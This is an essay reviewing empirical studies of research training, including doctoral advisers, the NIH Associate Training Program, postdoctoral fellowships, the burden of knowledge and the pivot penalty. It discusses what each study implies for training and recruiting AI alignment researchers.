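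The same study found that larger classes produced proportionally more research. Each additional student added about 1.4 to 1.6 papers in leading journals over the six years after graduation, which is close to the average for all students. If admissions committees could identify the best future researchers, the last few students admitted should have added less than the average. Either the committees could not identify them, or the universities were turning away people who were about as good as those they admitted. The economics departments also seem to have had spare advisers. An AI safety programme with many promising applicants might also be able to grow without a large fall in quality, but only if it has enough good mentors.

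### Junior and senior advisers

Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, compared advisers at different career stages. They linked 250,838 people who earned doctorates at 312 American universities between 2006 and 2019 to their main advisers. An adviser counted as early-career if they were within 10 years of their own doctorate for most of the student's training, and late-career if they were more than 20 years past it. The researchers used coarsened exact matching, which compares people within broad groups that have similar characteristics. They matched on characteristics including the students' earlier publications, the year they started, their university's rank and their advisers' publication records.

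During the doctorate, students of late-career advisers published fewer papers than students of early-career advisers. The gap was about 6% of the average for their field and year, and the gap in citations was about 25% of the field average. Both gaps persisted for five years after graduation among those who were still publishing. Students of early-career advisers also had 27.5% higher odds of getting an American faculty job. If 20% of the late-career advisers' students got such jobs, about 24% of the early-career advisers' students would.

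In mathematics and computing, the difference in faculty jobs between students of early- and late-career advisers disappeared once Hong and colleagues controlled for how much the students had published. Students of late-career advisers in these fields were more likely to keep working with their adviser's collaborators after graduating, which may help someone who wants to build a research team.

Younger advisers may have more time for each student and a greater need to publish, since many are still working towards tenure. But Hong and colleagues did not measure how much time advisers spent with students, and they acknowledge that their matching may miss lasting differences between advisers. A better test would compare the early and late students of the same adviser, which they plan to do when they have older data. For now, the results are weak grounds for preferring junior mentors in a safety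 programme, and the average gap in the number of papers is small.

### Output under supervision and afterwards

A student who publishes well with a mentor may not do as well alone. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 239,931 mentor-trainee pairs in the biosciences. The study looked at papers in the 2.6% of journals that passed three citation-based tests, and treated the three years after graduation as part of training because doctoral work is often published late.

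Trainees who published in these journals during training had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor than similar trainees who had not. Over the five years after training, however, trainees whose share was 10 percentage points higher were only about 0.1 percentage points less likely to publish in one of these journals, and those who did published 4% fewer papers in them.

Dependence on a mentor could explain this, but so could differences between the trainees. A student who already has their own ideas may seek out other collaborators during the doctorate, and would probably have done well later with any mentor. Zeng and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers trainees had written, their mentor's citation record and the size of their network, and they say the results are not causal. They also had to exclude every pair that had not published together before the trainee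 graduated, which removed more than half of the 556,256 pairs linked to publication records. The excluded trainees include some who published nothing and some who worked independently, two of the most informative groups for studying how supervision affects independence.

Early success did not guarantee later success. About 27% of the trainees published in these journals during training but did not publish in them at a higher rate afterwards, while 13% published in them only after training. Papers written with a mentor are evidence that someone can carry out research, but a programme looking for people to lead research in future also needs to find out who chose the question.

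### Nobody has compared doctorates with the alternatives

None of these studies compares people who did a doctorate with similar people who spent the same years doing research without one, and there doesn't seem to be a good study that does. The evidence on advisers compares doctoral students only with each other, so it can suggest which kinds of doctorate work better, but not whether any of them works better than a research job.

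A high share of doctorates among research leads doesn't by itself show that a doctorate is the best preparation for the role. Suppose 80 of the 100 research leads at a group of AI companies have doctorates. If 80% of the people the companies originally hired as researchers also had doctorates, then those with and without one became research leads at the same rate. Even if people with doctorates became leads more often, they might have been more interested in leading research before they applied to doctoral programs.

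A good study would follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a doctoral place, for at least ten years, and record how many led useful research and when. This would be difficult because many of those who missed would start a doctorate somewhere else. Researchers would need enough rejected applicants who went into research jobs instead, and information about their work, much of which companies don't publish.

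### The dispute within AI safety

People in AI safety disagree about whether a doctorate is good training for research leads, and without a direct comparison they rely largely on experience. Those in favour mostly accept that an engineer who wants to carry out other people's experiments will learn faster in a company, but they argue that a doctorate helps people learn to choose questions. Testing an idea can take six months, so a researcher working alone gets few chances to find out whether their judgement is good. An experienced adviser can say within a week that an idea is unlikely to work, and explain why. Over several years a student can propose many ideas, hear what several researchers think of them and pursue the best ones, with secure funding and more freedom than most employees.

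Critics reply that companies often do this better. Many doctoral students see their supervisor once a week at most, and the supervisor may not be an expert on their topic. An employee on a good team can ask a colleague for help the same day. Companies also have more computing power and better access to the most advanced models, and their researchers hear sooner which safety problems are urgent. Some critics add that academic incentives teach students to write papers that impress reviewers rather than clear or useful ones. Many students also find the doctorate isolating, and some become depressed.

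Defenders of the doctorate answer that managers in companies often set the research agenda, so a junior employee may get excellent feedback on experiments but no practice in choosing them. They also say that doctoral students learn basic habits, such as comparing a method with a simple baseline and repeating an experiment enough times to know how uncertain the result is. New safety researchers without a doctorate or close mentoring sometimes miss these steps.

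Doctoral students spend most of their time on research, so someone who works on alignment throughout is already contributing. If a student spends four years of a six-year doctorate on alignment research that is as useful as what they would have done in a job, they lose two years of alignment work rather than six. If their supervisor works on something unrelated, they may lose nearly all six. Whether that is too long depends on how soon AI takes over the research.

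Evidence from academia supports the claim that doctoral students produce real research during their training. It gives less support to the claim that they learn to choose questions, since supervisors usually help define the project. For someone who wants to become a research lead, the mentor and topic probably matter more than whether the position comes with a degree. A doctorate with an adviser who works on alignment and lets students pursue their own ideas has most of the advantages its defenders describe. So does a research job with a similar mentor, though such jobs may be harder to find.

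## What short research placements and fellowships achieve

A doctorate takes nearly six years, but many people enter AI safety through a fellowship lasting only a few months. The closest historical parallel with good long-run data is probably the Associate Training Program, which brought newly qualified physicians into NIH laboratories for two or three years. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) traced the careers of 3,075 men who interviewed for the programme between 1965 and 1975, following them until retirement, death or 2017. It lost track of only 13 other applicants.

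### The NIH Associate Training Program

The programme began in 1953 with about 15 physicians and peaked at 229 in 1973. These associates usually joined after medical school and a first period of hospital training, and most worked under an NIH scientist at the main campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Some spent most of their time on research, while others also treated patients in the NIH hospital. They could take evening courses in basic science. The programme aimed to turn physicians into independent investigators, and Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate and one of its early scientists, stressed that associates should work on problems they had chosen themselves.

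The Vietnam War created much of the demand for places. The American government was drafting about two-thirds of new doctors, and time at the NIH counted as military service. By rough estimates, the share of eligible medical graduates who applied rose from about 20% in 1963 to nearly 80% in 1971. Anthony Fauci, who later directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, recalled, "I came down to the NIH because I didn't have any choice." After the draft ended, the programme struggled to fill its places.

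The programme is unusually informative because the military draft led many men to apply who would otherwise have had little interest in research. More than half of the applicants had never published a paper. The NIH screened them on their written applications, then interviewed the best to match them with a laboratory. Of the men who reached the interview, 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. Azoulay and colleagues could compare these groups only because an archivist found the unsuccessful candidates' index cards in 2015.

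Everyone in the comparison had applied and passed the first screen, which removes part of the selection effect, but the attendees still had better records. About 38% of them belonged to an elite medical honour society, compared with 26% of the others, and they had published an average of 1.0 papers before applying, compared with 0.6.

To adjust for these differences, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each man's probability of attending, p, from what the NIH could have known about him at the time. This included his medical school, honours, publications and intended hospital. They then gave each man a weight:

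1/p for attendees

1/(1 − p) for non-attendees

Suppose the NIH interviewed 100 applicants with publications and took 80 of them, and interviewed 100 without publications and took 40. Two-thirds of the attendees would have publications, compared with a quarter of the non-attendees. Weighting corrects this imbalance by counting each published attendee as 1.25 people (1/0.8) and each unpublished attendee as 2.5 (1/0.4), so that the published and unpublished attendees each add up to 100. Among the non-attendees, the 20 with publications count as 5 people each (1/0.2) and the 60 without count as 1.67 (1/0.6), which again makes 100 of each. Earlier publications then can't explain a difference in outcomes between attendees and non-attendees.

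For outcomes such as papers, the researchers also weighted by each man's estimated chance of leaving research straight after training, since full-time clinicians have little opportunity to publish. The results were as follows:

| Outcome | Attendees | Non-attendees | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-focused first job | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| Research-focused last job | 52% | 30% | +19 points |
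| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | +2.5 points |
| Papers after training | 77.8 | 37.3 | +64% |
| Citations to those papers | 5,131 | 1,988 | +78% |
| Own trainees who won an R01 | 0.76 | 0.21 | +62% |

The elite here are people who won a Nobel Prize or one of two prestigious research appointments or awards, or who are members of the American national academies of science or medicine. All seven Nobel Prize winners were attendees.

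Attendance multiplied the odds of choosing research as a first job by 2.17, which Azoulay and colleagues summarise as attendees being twice as likely to choose it. If half of a group would have gone into research anyway, that increase in odds raises the share to 68%, which is well short of double. For rare outcomes, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so the 77% higher odds of joining the elite mean that attendees' chances were more than 70% higher.

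### When the gains appeared

Attendees gained most of their lead in publications in the third to fifth years after medical school, when most of them were at the NIH. They published an average of 6.1 papers during training, compared with 2.4 for non-attendees. After weighting, attendees still published about twice as many. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since physicians working in a laboratory have more to publish than those working on a hospital ward.

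Attendees therefore had a large lead when they started their independent careers, and they kept it. In the unadjusted figures, the gap in annual papers narrowed somewhat in mid-career and widened again later. With weighting, it narrowed less. Attendees published significantly more in every period, but the size of the effect did not differ significantly between periods.

Attendees also continued the same style of research after training. They published more than twice as many basic science papers as similar non-attendees, and about 50% more papers connecting laboratory work with disease. There was no clear difference in the number of papers on other clinical research.

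### How much of the effect is selection

The weights can correct only for differences that Azoulay and colleagues could measure. If interviewers recognised promising scientists in ways that the index cards didn't record, the estimates would overstate the programme's effect. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the interviewers could do this. Former selectors recalled how hard it was to choose between candidates, and research suggests that unstructured interviews add little to a CV. In 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school admit 50 students whom it had rejected after interviews, and they did about as well as their classmates. But spotting a future scientist may be easier or harder than spotting a competent doctor.

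The researchers also calculated that unmeasured differences would have to be about 1.7 times as important as the measured ones to account for the whole publication effect. The size of the effect is less certain. When they removed the applicants with the most extreme weights, the gain in papers fell from 64% to 52%, and a stricter cut reduced it to 46%. Men who stayed for a third year published 106% more than non-attendees, while those who stayed two years published 49% more. The extra year may have helped, but supervisors had also had two years to decide whom to keep, so they may have chosen the more productive men.

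It seems likely that the programme had a large effect, though perhaps not as large as 64%.

### A fellowship for people already in research

NIH postdoctoral fellowships gave much smaller gains. These awards, known as F32s, fund up to three years of research, usually by someone who has just finished a doctorate. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications between 1980 and 2000 and found that winning a fellowship led to about one additional paper over the next five years, a 20% increase.

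They used regression discontinuity, but the funding cut-off did not fully determine who received a fellowship, because NIH staff funded some applications out of order and some winners turned the money down. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007), gives the details. A score on the winning side of the cut-off raised an applicant's probability of receiving a fellowship by 34 percentage points. Dividing the jump in papers at the cut-off by this jump in probability gives the effect of the fellowship itself. The estimate of 0.86 extra papers therefore corresponds to a jump of about 0.29 papers at the cut-off (0.86 × 0.34).

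The fellows' lead does not seem to have faded. In years six to ten, the same method gave a gain of 1.2 papers on a base of 5.8. This estimate was imprecise, and a simpler regression gave about half as much. The fellowship had no clear effect on citations in the first five years, or on how much NIH funding fellows received in years six to ten.

Many biomedical scientists wait longer than that for their first R01. In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) followed people who had applied for the same fellowship between 1996 and 2008, and counted any later grants up to 2015 without a ten-year limit. Winning the fellowship raised the probability of a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and of an R01 by 2.6 to 4.6 points. About 12% of the unsuccessful applicants in their main sample eventually received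 an R01, so the R01 gain is substantial in relative terms.

Heggeness and colleagues matched fellowship winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and characteristics. They argue that regression discontinuity does not suit these fellowships. About one application in eight received a decision out of line with its score, because staff also considered how well projects fitted their institute's priorities.

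Their objection does not clearly overturn the earlier result. Jacob and Lefgren knew about the out-of-order awards, and their method uses only the variation in funding that comes from which side of the cut-off an applicant's score fell on. Matching can also be biased, because staff who depart from the scores may favour the people they expect to succeed. The matched estimates also vary with the method. In a more closely balanced sample, matching on the review score alone gave an R01 effect of only 1.0 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018), estimated the effect at 4.6 to 6.1 points.

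### What trainees would have done otherwise

A programme's effect on someone is the difference between what they do after it and what they would have done without it. Suppose two programmes each train ten people, all of whom become productive researchers. If nine of the people in the first programme would have become equally productive without it, but only four of those in the second, then the first programme has added one researcher and the second has added six, even though their graduates have identical records.

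The fellowship applicants were close to the first case. The NIH required them to have a mentor and a host institution to receive the award, so an applicant who lost could often do similar work in the same laboratory, with the mentor paying from another grant. Heggeness and colleagues list this among the usual options, along with a place on a training grant, foundation money or a second application. Some people left academic research. Jacob and Lefgren found that more than 90% of all applicants published at least one paper in the next five years, although mistaken name matches inflate that figure.

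A physician rejected by the NIH programme could easily become a full-time doctor, whereas a rejected fellowship applicant usually remained a scientist. Among the men who did not attend the NIH programme, 54% went into clinical practice in their first job after training, compared with 30% of attendees. By the end of their careers, the figures were 66% and 44%.

But the programme did more than keep physicians out of clinical practice. Many non-attendees received research training at universities, and attendees trained for only about six months longer in total. Among the 2,584 men who published at least once after training, attendees still published 48% more papers than similar non-attendees. The NIH seems to have trained people better than the alternatives did, so the quality of those alternatives also matters.

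The effect was smaller for later applicants, which fits this explanation. Attendance increased the number of papers by 103% for men who applied in 1965–1969, 77% for those who applied in 1970–1972, and only 15% for those who applied in 1973–1975, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Azoulay and colleagues think the effect shrank mainly because good research training had become available elsewhere. The end of the draft may also have weakened the pool of applicants. The earliest figure relies on only 78 non-attendees. Even in the last period, attendance raised the share taking research jobs by 13.5 percentage points.

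In another check, the researchers excluded 218 non-attendees who had started their independent careers straight after hospital training and so had probably done little research. The gain in papers fell from 64% to 48%. The study describes the effects in this comparison as similar or higher, which is true for careers but not for papers. The check is imperfect because the excluded men may have been less interested in research from the start, but it suggests that part of the 64% came from comparing attendees with people who had little research training of any kind.

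Research grants show a similar pattern. Jacob and Lefgren also studied R01s, which averaged $1.7 million and went mainly to established scientists. Winning one raised output by only about 7% over five years. Unsuccessful applicants' papers were just as likely as winners' papers to list a funding source, so the applicants or their co-authors had apparently found money elsewhere. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that young Russian medical scientists who won grants produced no more than rejected applicants did as a result. Grants may add little for people who could do much the same work without them.

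Different alternatives probably don't explain the whole gap between the 64% and 20% estimates. The physicians' figure covers entire careers, while the fellows' figure covers five years. The fellowship estimate also applies mainly to people near the cut-off, while the physician study averages over everyone who interviewed. The regression discontinuity used in the fellowship study deals with unmeasured differences between applicants better than the weighting used in the physician study, so selection may inflate the physicians' figure more.

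### How far the parallel with AI safety holds

How these results apply to AI safety fellows depends first on their prior training. A fellow who has never done research is like the physicians. One who already has a doctorate in machine learning is more like the postdoctoral fellows, who could already do research and had somewhere to do it. The fellowship may still change what the fellow with a doctorate works on, but it probably adds less to their skill.

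AI safety has no equivalent of the draft, which led people to apply to the NIH who would otherwise have had little reason to consider a research career. People who apply to a safety fellowship presumably already want to work on safety, and some of those it rejects will join another programme or find a job in the field. Suppose one fellow would otherwise have spent the next five years building payment software, and another would have joined a safety team two months later. Even if they go on to write equally good papers, the programme has achieved far more by admitting the first.

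NIH associates also stayed much longer than most MATS fellows. Only 12 stayed for a year or less, too few to estimate the effect of short placements. If the 49% gain from a two-year stay had built up evenly, the three months of a typical MATS fellowship would have produced about 6%, but there is no strong reason to expect an even build-up. A programme that mainly introduces people to a field and its researchers may achieve much of its effect in the first few weeks, while learning to choose good questions probably takes longer.

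The NIH was also one of the best places in the world for biomedical research, and the draft concentrated talented young physicians there. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that large cohorts, early exposure to research and an emphasis on independence may all have helped, but they could not separate their effects. A safety fellowship with excellent mentors might reproduce some of these effects. One that expands faster than its supply of good mentors could lose the advantage that the NIH had over other training.

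Most of the physicians' extra output also came too late to help a funder who expects a deadline within a few years. Attendees published perhaps two or three extra papers each during training, and the study's estimates imply roughly 26 to 28 extra papers each afterwards, over careers that averaged about 38 years. So only about a tenth of the extra papers had appeared by the time training ended, about six years after medical school. The Nobel Prizes and the successful trainees came later still.

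Getting someone into alignment research sooner matters more if human research will only matter for a short time. A fellowship that only brings someone into the field two years sooner adds 5% to a 40-year career, but if human research will matter for only another five years, those two years are 40% of the time available. A safety programme could therefore be worthwhile even if most of its fellows would eventually have entered the field without it.

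Finding out what fellows would have done without a programme requires information about applicants it turned away. Azoulay and colleagues recommend that programmes with more applicants than places plan an evaluation from the start. A safety fellowship could admit its clear favourites, choose at random among the applicants it finds hard to rank, and ask everyone in that middle group two years later what they are working on. If 70% of those admitted from the middle group and 50% of those turned away from it were doing safety research by then, the fellowship would need about 90 people of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small programme would have to combine several cohorts.

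## Reaching the frontier of a field and switching into it from another

How long someone needs to prepare for research depends on how much there is to learn and how much of it they already know. A newcomer has to learn enough earlier work to avoid repeating it and to recognise a promising question. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates, so each generation of inventors has to study longer or specialise more narrowly. This matters for alignment because the field is fairly new, and many of the people who could work on it trained in something else.

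### The burden of knowledge

In Jones's model, people who want to become inventors first choose how much to learn. An area of knowledge has a depth, D, the amount there is to know about it. Each person chooses a breadth, b, the share of the area they will master, from 0 to 1. They therefore learn an amount b × D, and the more they learn, the more their education costs.

Once trained, inventors get ideas at random. Each idea requires a certain breadth of expertise, k. If k is no larger than the inventor's own breadth, b, the inventor can carry out the idea alone. Otherwise they need one or more teammates who know the rest.

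Suppose an area has a depth of 10 and Leo learns 5 units of it, so his breadth, the share of the area he knows, is 0.5. If ideas are equally likely to need any breadth between 0 and 1, he can carry out half of his ideas alone. A generation later, the depth has doubled to 20. Mira studies for longer than Leo did and learns 6 units, but her breadth is only 0.3, so she needs teammates for 70% of her ideas, compared with 50% for Leo.

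Longer training wouldn't by itself show that the burden had grown. In the model, people also study longer when inventions become more valuable, for example because more customers can use them. Narrower expertise and larger teams are better evidence, because they appear only if the depth of knowledge grows faster than study time. Depth could also fall in the model if a discovery made older knowledge unnecessary.

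In the working-paper version of the study, Jones (2005) tested these predictions on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents don't list inventors' birth dates, so he looked inventors up on a public records website and found about 56,000 of them. The average age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Average team size rose from 1.70 inventors to 2.25 over the period. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely each decade to switch to a different technology between patents.

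The trend in age is probably the least reliable of these results. The inventors whose ages Jones found were not a random sample, and the data named inventors only from 1975 on, so an older inventor's first recorded patent might not have been their first. To reduce this problem, he counted only people who first appeared in the data after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35. Age at first invention is also only a proxy for training, since it includes the time people spend finding a job and getting their first invention to work.

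### When Nobel laureates did their best work

Nobel Prizes provide a longer record. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, worked out how old 525 laureates were when they did the work that won them the prize. The mean ages were as follows:

| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

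The change over time was much larger than the differences between fields, which were at most three years in the whole sample. A related study, *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008), found that great inventors and laureates had become especially unproductive when young and did not make up for it by producing more after middle age.

In physics, however, the age at which laureates did their prize-winning work fell before it rose. The share who did that work by age 30 peaked at 31% in about 1923. The share who did it by 40 peaked at 78% in about 1934, then fell to 19% by 2000. The dates of the peaks are uncertain because each decade has few laureates, but they are close to the period when physicists were developing quantum mechanics.

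Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he formulated his version of quantum mechanics in 1925. Two years earlier he had nearly failed his doctoral exams because he knew so little about classical electromagnetism. This gap evidently did little to hold him back. A student could reach the frontier without learning all of the old physics if the new physics had made much of it less useful.

To test this idea, Jones and Weinberg examined the 100 most-cited papers in each field every year and measured the age of the work those papers cited. Physics papers relied most heavily on recent work in about 1935, close to the peak in achievement by young physicists. Established physicists also began citing newer work, so the change didn't come only from young people entering the field. Weinberg told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that this reliance on recent work suggests older scientists had no advantage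 at the time.

Physics had also become more theoretical, and theorists did their prize-winning work about 4.4 years earlier than experimenters. This shift explains some of the fall in age but not all, because the same rise and fall in achievement at a young age appeared within each group. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have shown what caused the pattern.

The ages at which laureates did their prize-winning work are a loose guide to how long researchers take to become productive. If Sinatra and colleagues are right that a scientist's best paper can come anywhere in their sequence of papers, the scientist's age when it appears depends on how long they keep publishing as well as how long they trained. Laureates who took a year longer to get a doctorate did their prize-winning work, on average, only about 0.3 years later. Shortening someone's training by a year might therefore bring their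 best work forward by much less than a year.

### Is alignment a young field?

The quantum example suggests that people can enter a young field faster because there is less prior work to learn. If so, alignment researchers might need less training than the academic averages imply.

Jones's patent data count against this. The average age at first invention was 29 in 30 of 36 areas of technology, including furniture and nuclear equipment. He included only people aged 25 to 35, which limited how much the averages could differ, but he reports that the result also held for other age ranges. Average team size did differ between areas, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs.

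The model predicts this pattern. People move into whichever areas pay best until an inventor can expect to earn about the same in each, and they spend the same fraction of those expected earnings on education. In a shallow area they use their training to become broader, so they start no sooner than anyone else. But this assumes they choose their training with a whole career in mind. In the model, someone who expected a much shorter research career would spend less on education, because they would have less time to benefit. A shallow field may therefore give a funder with a close deadline the option of shorter training, even if most people in such fields don't take it.

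Alignment seems shallow in some ways. It has little settled theory of its own, and its researchers still disagree about which problems matter most. Someone could probably read the main papers on a single topic, such as detecting deception by language models, within a few months.

But much alignment research depends on machine learning, which is a far larger field. To test whether a training method makes a model more honest, a researcher has to know how to train the model, measure its honesty and tell a real improvement from noise. They also need to know which results from earlier models are likely to hold for newer ones. None of this is specific to alignment, but a newcomer without it will struggle to run useful experiments. More mathematical or philosophical work on alignment may need less of it.

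Machine learning may favour newcomers in one respect, because its methods change quickly and some of what an experienced researcher knows is out of date. Jones and Weinberg's method could help to test this for alignment, by comparing the age of the work that leading papers cite in alignment and in other fields. No such study seems to exist, and the result would need careful interpretation. A field can cite mostly recent papers because old ones no longer matter or because it produces so many new ones. In the second case, a newcomer still has a lot to read.

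Alignment's questions are much newer than its methods, so someone who already knows the methods may be able to enter the field quickly. For everyone else, the time needed probably depends on how far their earlier training is from machine learning.

### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what happens when researchers change direction. It gives each new paper a pivot score by comparing the journals the paper cites with the journals its author cited over the previous three years:

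pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a lists how many times the author's earlier papers cited each journal, and b does the same for the new paper. a · b is the product of the two counts for each journal, summed over all journals. |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in a.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times. Her new paper cites A 15 times and a third journal, C, 20 times. Only A is on both lists, so a · b is 30 × 15 = 450. The lengths are |a| = √(30² + 40²) = 50 and |b| = √(15² + 20²) = 25. Her pivot is 1 − 450/(50 × 25) = 0.64. The pivot would be 0 if the new paper cited only A and B, in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the paper cited neither of them.

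Hill and colleagues found that papers tend to have less impact the further they are from a researcher's earlier work, a decline they call the pivot penalty. Across 25.8 million papers, 7.4% of those closest to the researcher's earlier work became hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The penalty also appears in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades, as one might expect if the burden of knowledge is increasing.

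The gap is much smaller when Hill and colleagues compare papers by the same researcher. Part of the difference between 7.4% and 2.2% therefore reflects who makes large pivots rather than the effect of pivoting. For example, suppose 8% of Dana's papers become hits when they are close to her earlier work and 7% when they are distant from it, while Eli's rates are 3% and 2%. Dana writes 90 close papers and 10 distant ones, and Eli writes 10 close papers and 90 distant ones. Together, 7.5% of their close papers become hits but only 2.5% of their distant ones. That is a gap of five percentage points, although each researcher's own hit rate is only one point lower for distant papers.

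A funder predicting how a particular researcher will do should therefore use the smaller gap. The larger gap is more useful for predicting how a mixed group of people who have chosen to pivot will do.

The penalty also appears before publication. Preprints with the largest pivots were 35% less likely to be published than those with the smallest. For example, if 60% of the preprints with the smallest pivots reached a journal, only 39% of those with the largest would. A study that counts only published papers may understate the penalty, since some of the weakest work with large pivots is never published.

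### When events force researchers to move

Researchers may change direction because their old work was going badly, and their next papers might then have done badly whether or not they moved. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that gave researchers an outside reason to move, such as retractions and the COVID-19 pandemic. A retraction can push researchers who were building on the retracted paper into other topics, and the pandemic drew scientists from many fields into research on the virus.

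The pivot penalty was substantial in both kinds of event. In 2020 scientists published about 95,500 papers on COVID-19. These scientists had pivoted by very different amounts, and Hill and colleagues give three examples, with pivots of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95. Papers by those who had pivoted further tended to have less impact.

Some researchers can enter a new topic more easily than others, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. At the start of 2020, almost nobody had read or written anything about the virus, but scientists who already worked on related subjects still had an advantage, presumably because the new research relied on older knowledge of viruses, immunity and epidemics. Alignment relies on machine learning in much the same way.

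### Expertise or reputation?

Researchers who switch fields may do worse work because they know less about the new subject. Or their work may be just as good but receive less attention because they are unknown in the new field. A training programme can teach the subject, but if reputation is the problem, introductions and well-known co-authors might help more.

Several results suggest that a lack of expertise explains at least part of the penalty. Hill and colleagues found the penalty at different career stages, including among early-career researchers, who have had less time to build a reputation. Inventors' large pivots also led to less valuable patents, judging by how the owner's share price moved on the day each patent was issued. Investors probably care less than academics about whether an inventor is well known in a field. Papers with large pivots drew less on established combinations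 of earlier work, as one would expect from people who didn't know the new literature well.

Reputation could still matter. Young researchers have some reputation, and share prices are a noisy measure of what an invention is worth. None of these tests compares people with the same expertise but different reputations.

### Criticism of the pivot study

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, asked one reviewer to assess an earlier version of the study. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the reviewer praised the study's data and broad relevance but thought it did not examine the benefits of pivoting closely enough. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the results, and questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field.

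Hill and colleagues answer the last point well. They recalculated the scores using 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals and still found a penalty. They also checked whether faulty name matching had created false pivots, as it had created false signs of independence in the biomedical data that Zhou and Sun examined. For ten authors with pivots above 0.95, they compared 158 papers with CVs and other public profiles. The large majority matched, including all ten papers with very high pivots.

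The concern about timing is harder to dismiss. A poor first paper in a new field may still be worth writing, because the author learns enough from it to write a better fifth one. The score covers only the previous three years, so a physicist who publishes nothing but alignment papers for three years will then count as having a small pivot. The penalty for a large pivot therefore describes the move itself rather than the rest of the career, though the physicist may not have caught up by then. A funder with a ten-year deadline can wait for someone to catch up more easily than a funder with a three-year one.

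Pivoting may also benefit other researchers. A physicist's first alignment paper might introduce a technique that others use to write much better papers. Comparing each paper's own citations with how far its author pivoted would capture little of that value.

### Changing field at the start of a career

Hill and colleagues included only researchers with at least five papers, so their results provide little evidence about people who change field before publishing anything. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) covers this earlier stage, using 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the doctorate.

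Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between subjects by how much the wording of their research abstracts differed. On this scale, moving from computer hardware to theoretical computer science scored 0.07, from physics to astronomy 0.32, and from psychology to neuroscience 0.64. The average pivoter had moved 0.305, about as far as from physics to astronomy.

Applicants who had moved that far were 5.3% less likely to receive an offer than similar applicants who had stayed in their subject. With an overall admission rate of 15%, that is a difference of only 0.8 percentage points. A recommender who published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of this disadvantage, though the result was statistically clear under only two of the study's three measures of distance.

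Once enrolled, the average pivoter had a 10.7% lower hazard of graduating. For example, if 30% of the remaining students who had not changed subject graduated in a given year, about 27% of the remaining average pivoters would. The estimate also reflects students who never graduated, and the data are consistent with anything from a 1% to a 19% lower hazard.

Xiang and colleagues found no detectable difference between pivoters and other students in how much they published after enrolling or how often other researchers cited them. Pivoters were also no more likely to be among the top 20% of their class for citations, so there was little sign that changing subject raised the chance of exceptional success. The study could still have missed a moderate difference. The researchers matched students to publications by name and assumed that the 28% they couldn't find had published nothing.

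These results are not causal. The university may have admitted students who changed subject only when they were impressive in ways the data don't show, in which case the true disadvantage of changing subject would be larger. On the other hand, students who like to change direction may be more likely to leave a doctorate for reasons unrelated to their lack of background.

### How the two studies fit together

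Established researchers who moved to a distant field wrote fewer highly cited papers. New doctoral students who changed subject published about as much as their classmates but graduated more slowly. One likely reason for the difference is that students have less to lose. A scientist with 15 years' experience gives up much of what made their earlier papers good, including their knowledge of the literature and their collaborators, while a new doctoral student has little of either.

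Doctoral students also have supervisors who already know the new field. Supervisors usually help to define the project, as the survey of Quebec students showed, so a student can work on a sensible question before knowing enough to think of one. Changing subject might then mean extra time on courses and background reading rather than worse papers. Neither study tested this explanation, and they used different measures of distance and success. A student who moved from physics to astronomy has changed fields much less than a scientist whose new paper cites none of the journals they cited before.

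Still, the findings are compatible with a simple explanation: everyone loses some time when they change fields, and established researchers lose more because they have built up more knowledge that they can no longer use. The findings also suggest that a mentor who knows the new field could be especially valuable to people switching into it.

A safety programme may avoid some of the delay that Xiang and colleagues found. Doctoral students often have to pass courses and exams across a whole discipline. Someone joining an alignment project can limit their study to the parts of machine learning that the project needs, although they will then be less prepared to choose the next project themselves.

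### How much it costs to change scientists' minds

Established scientists are also reluctant to move. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered grants for research on particular topics. He found that persuading a scientist to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount of money.

Scientists mostly applied when the topic was already close to their own work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports the study's finding that being in the top 1% for similarity to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Offering more money also attracted applicants, but it mattered far less.

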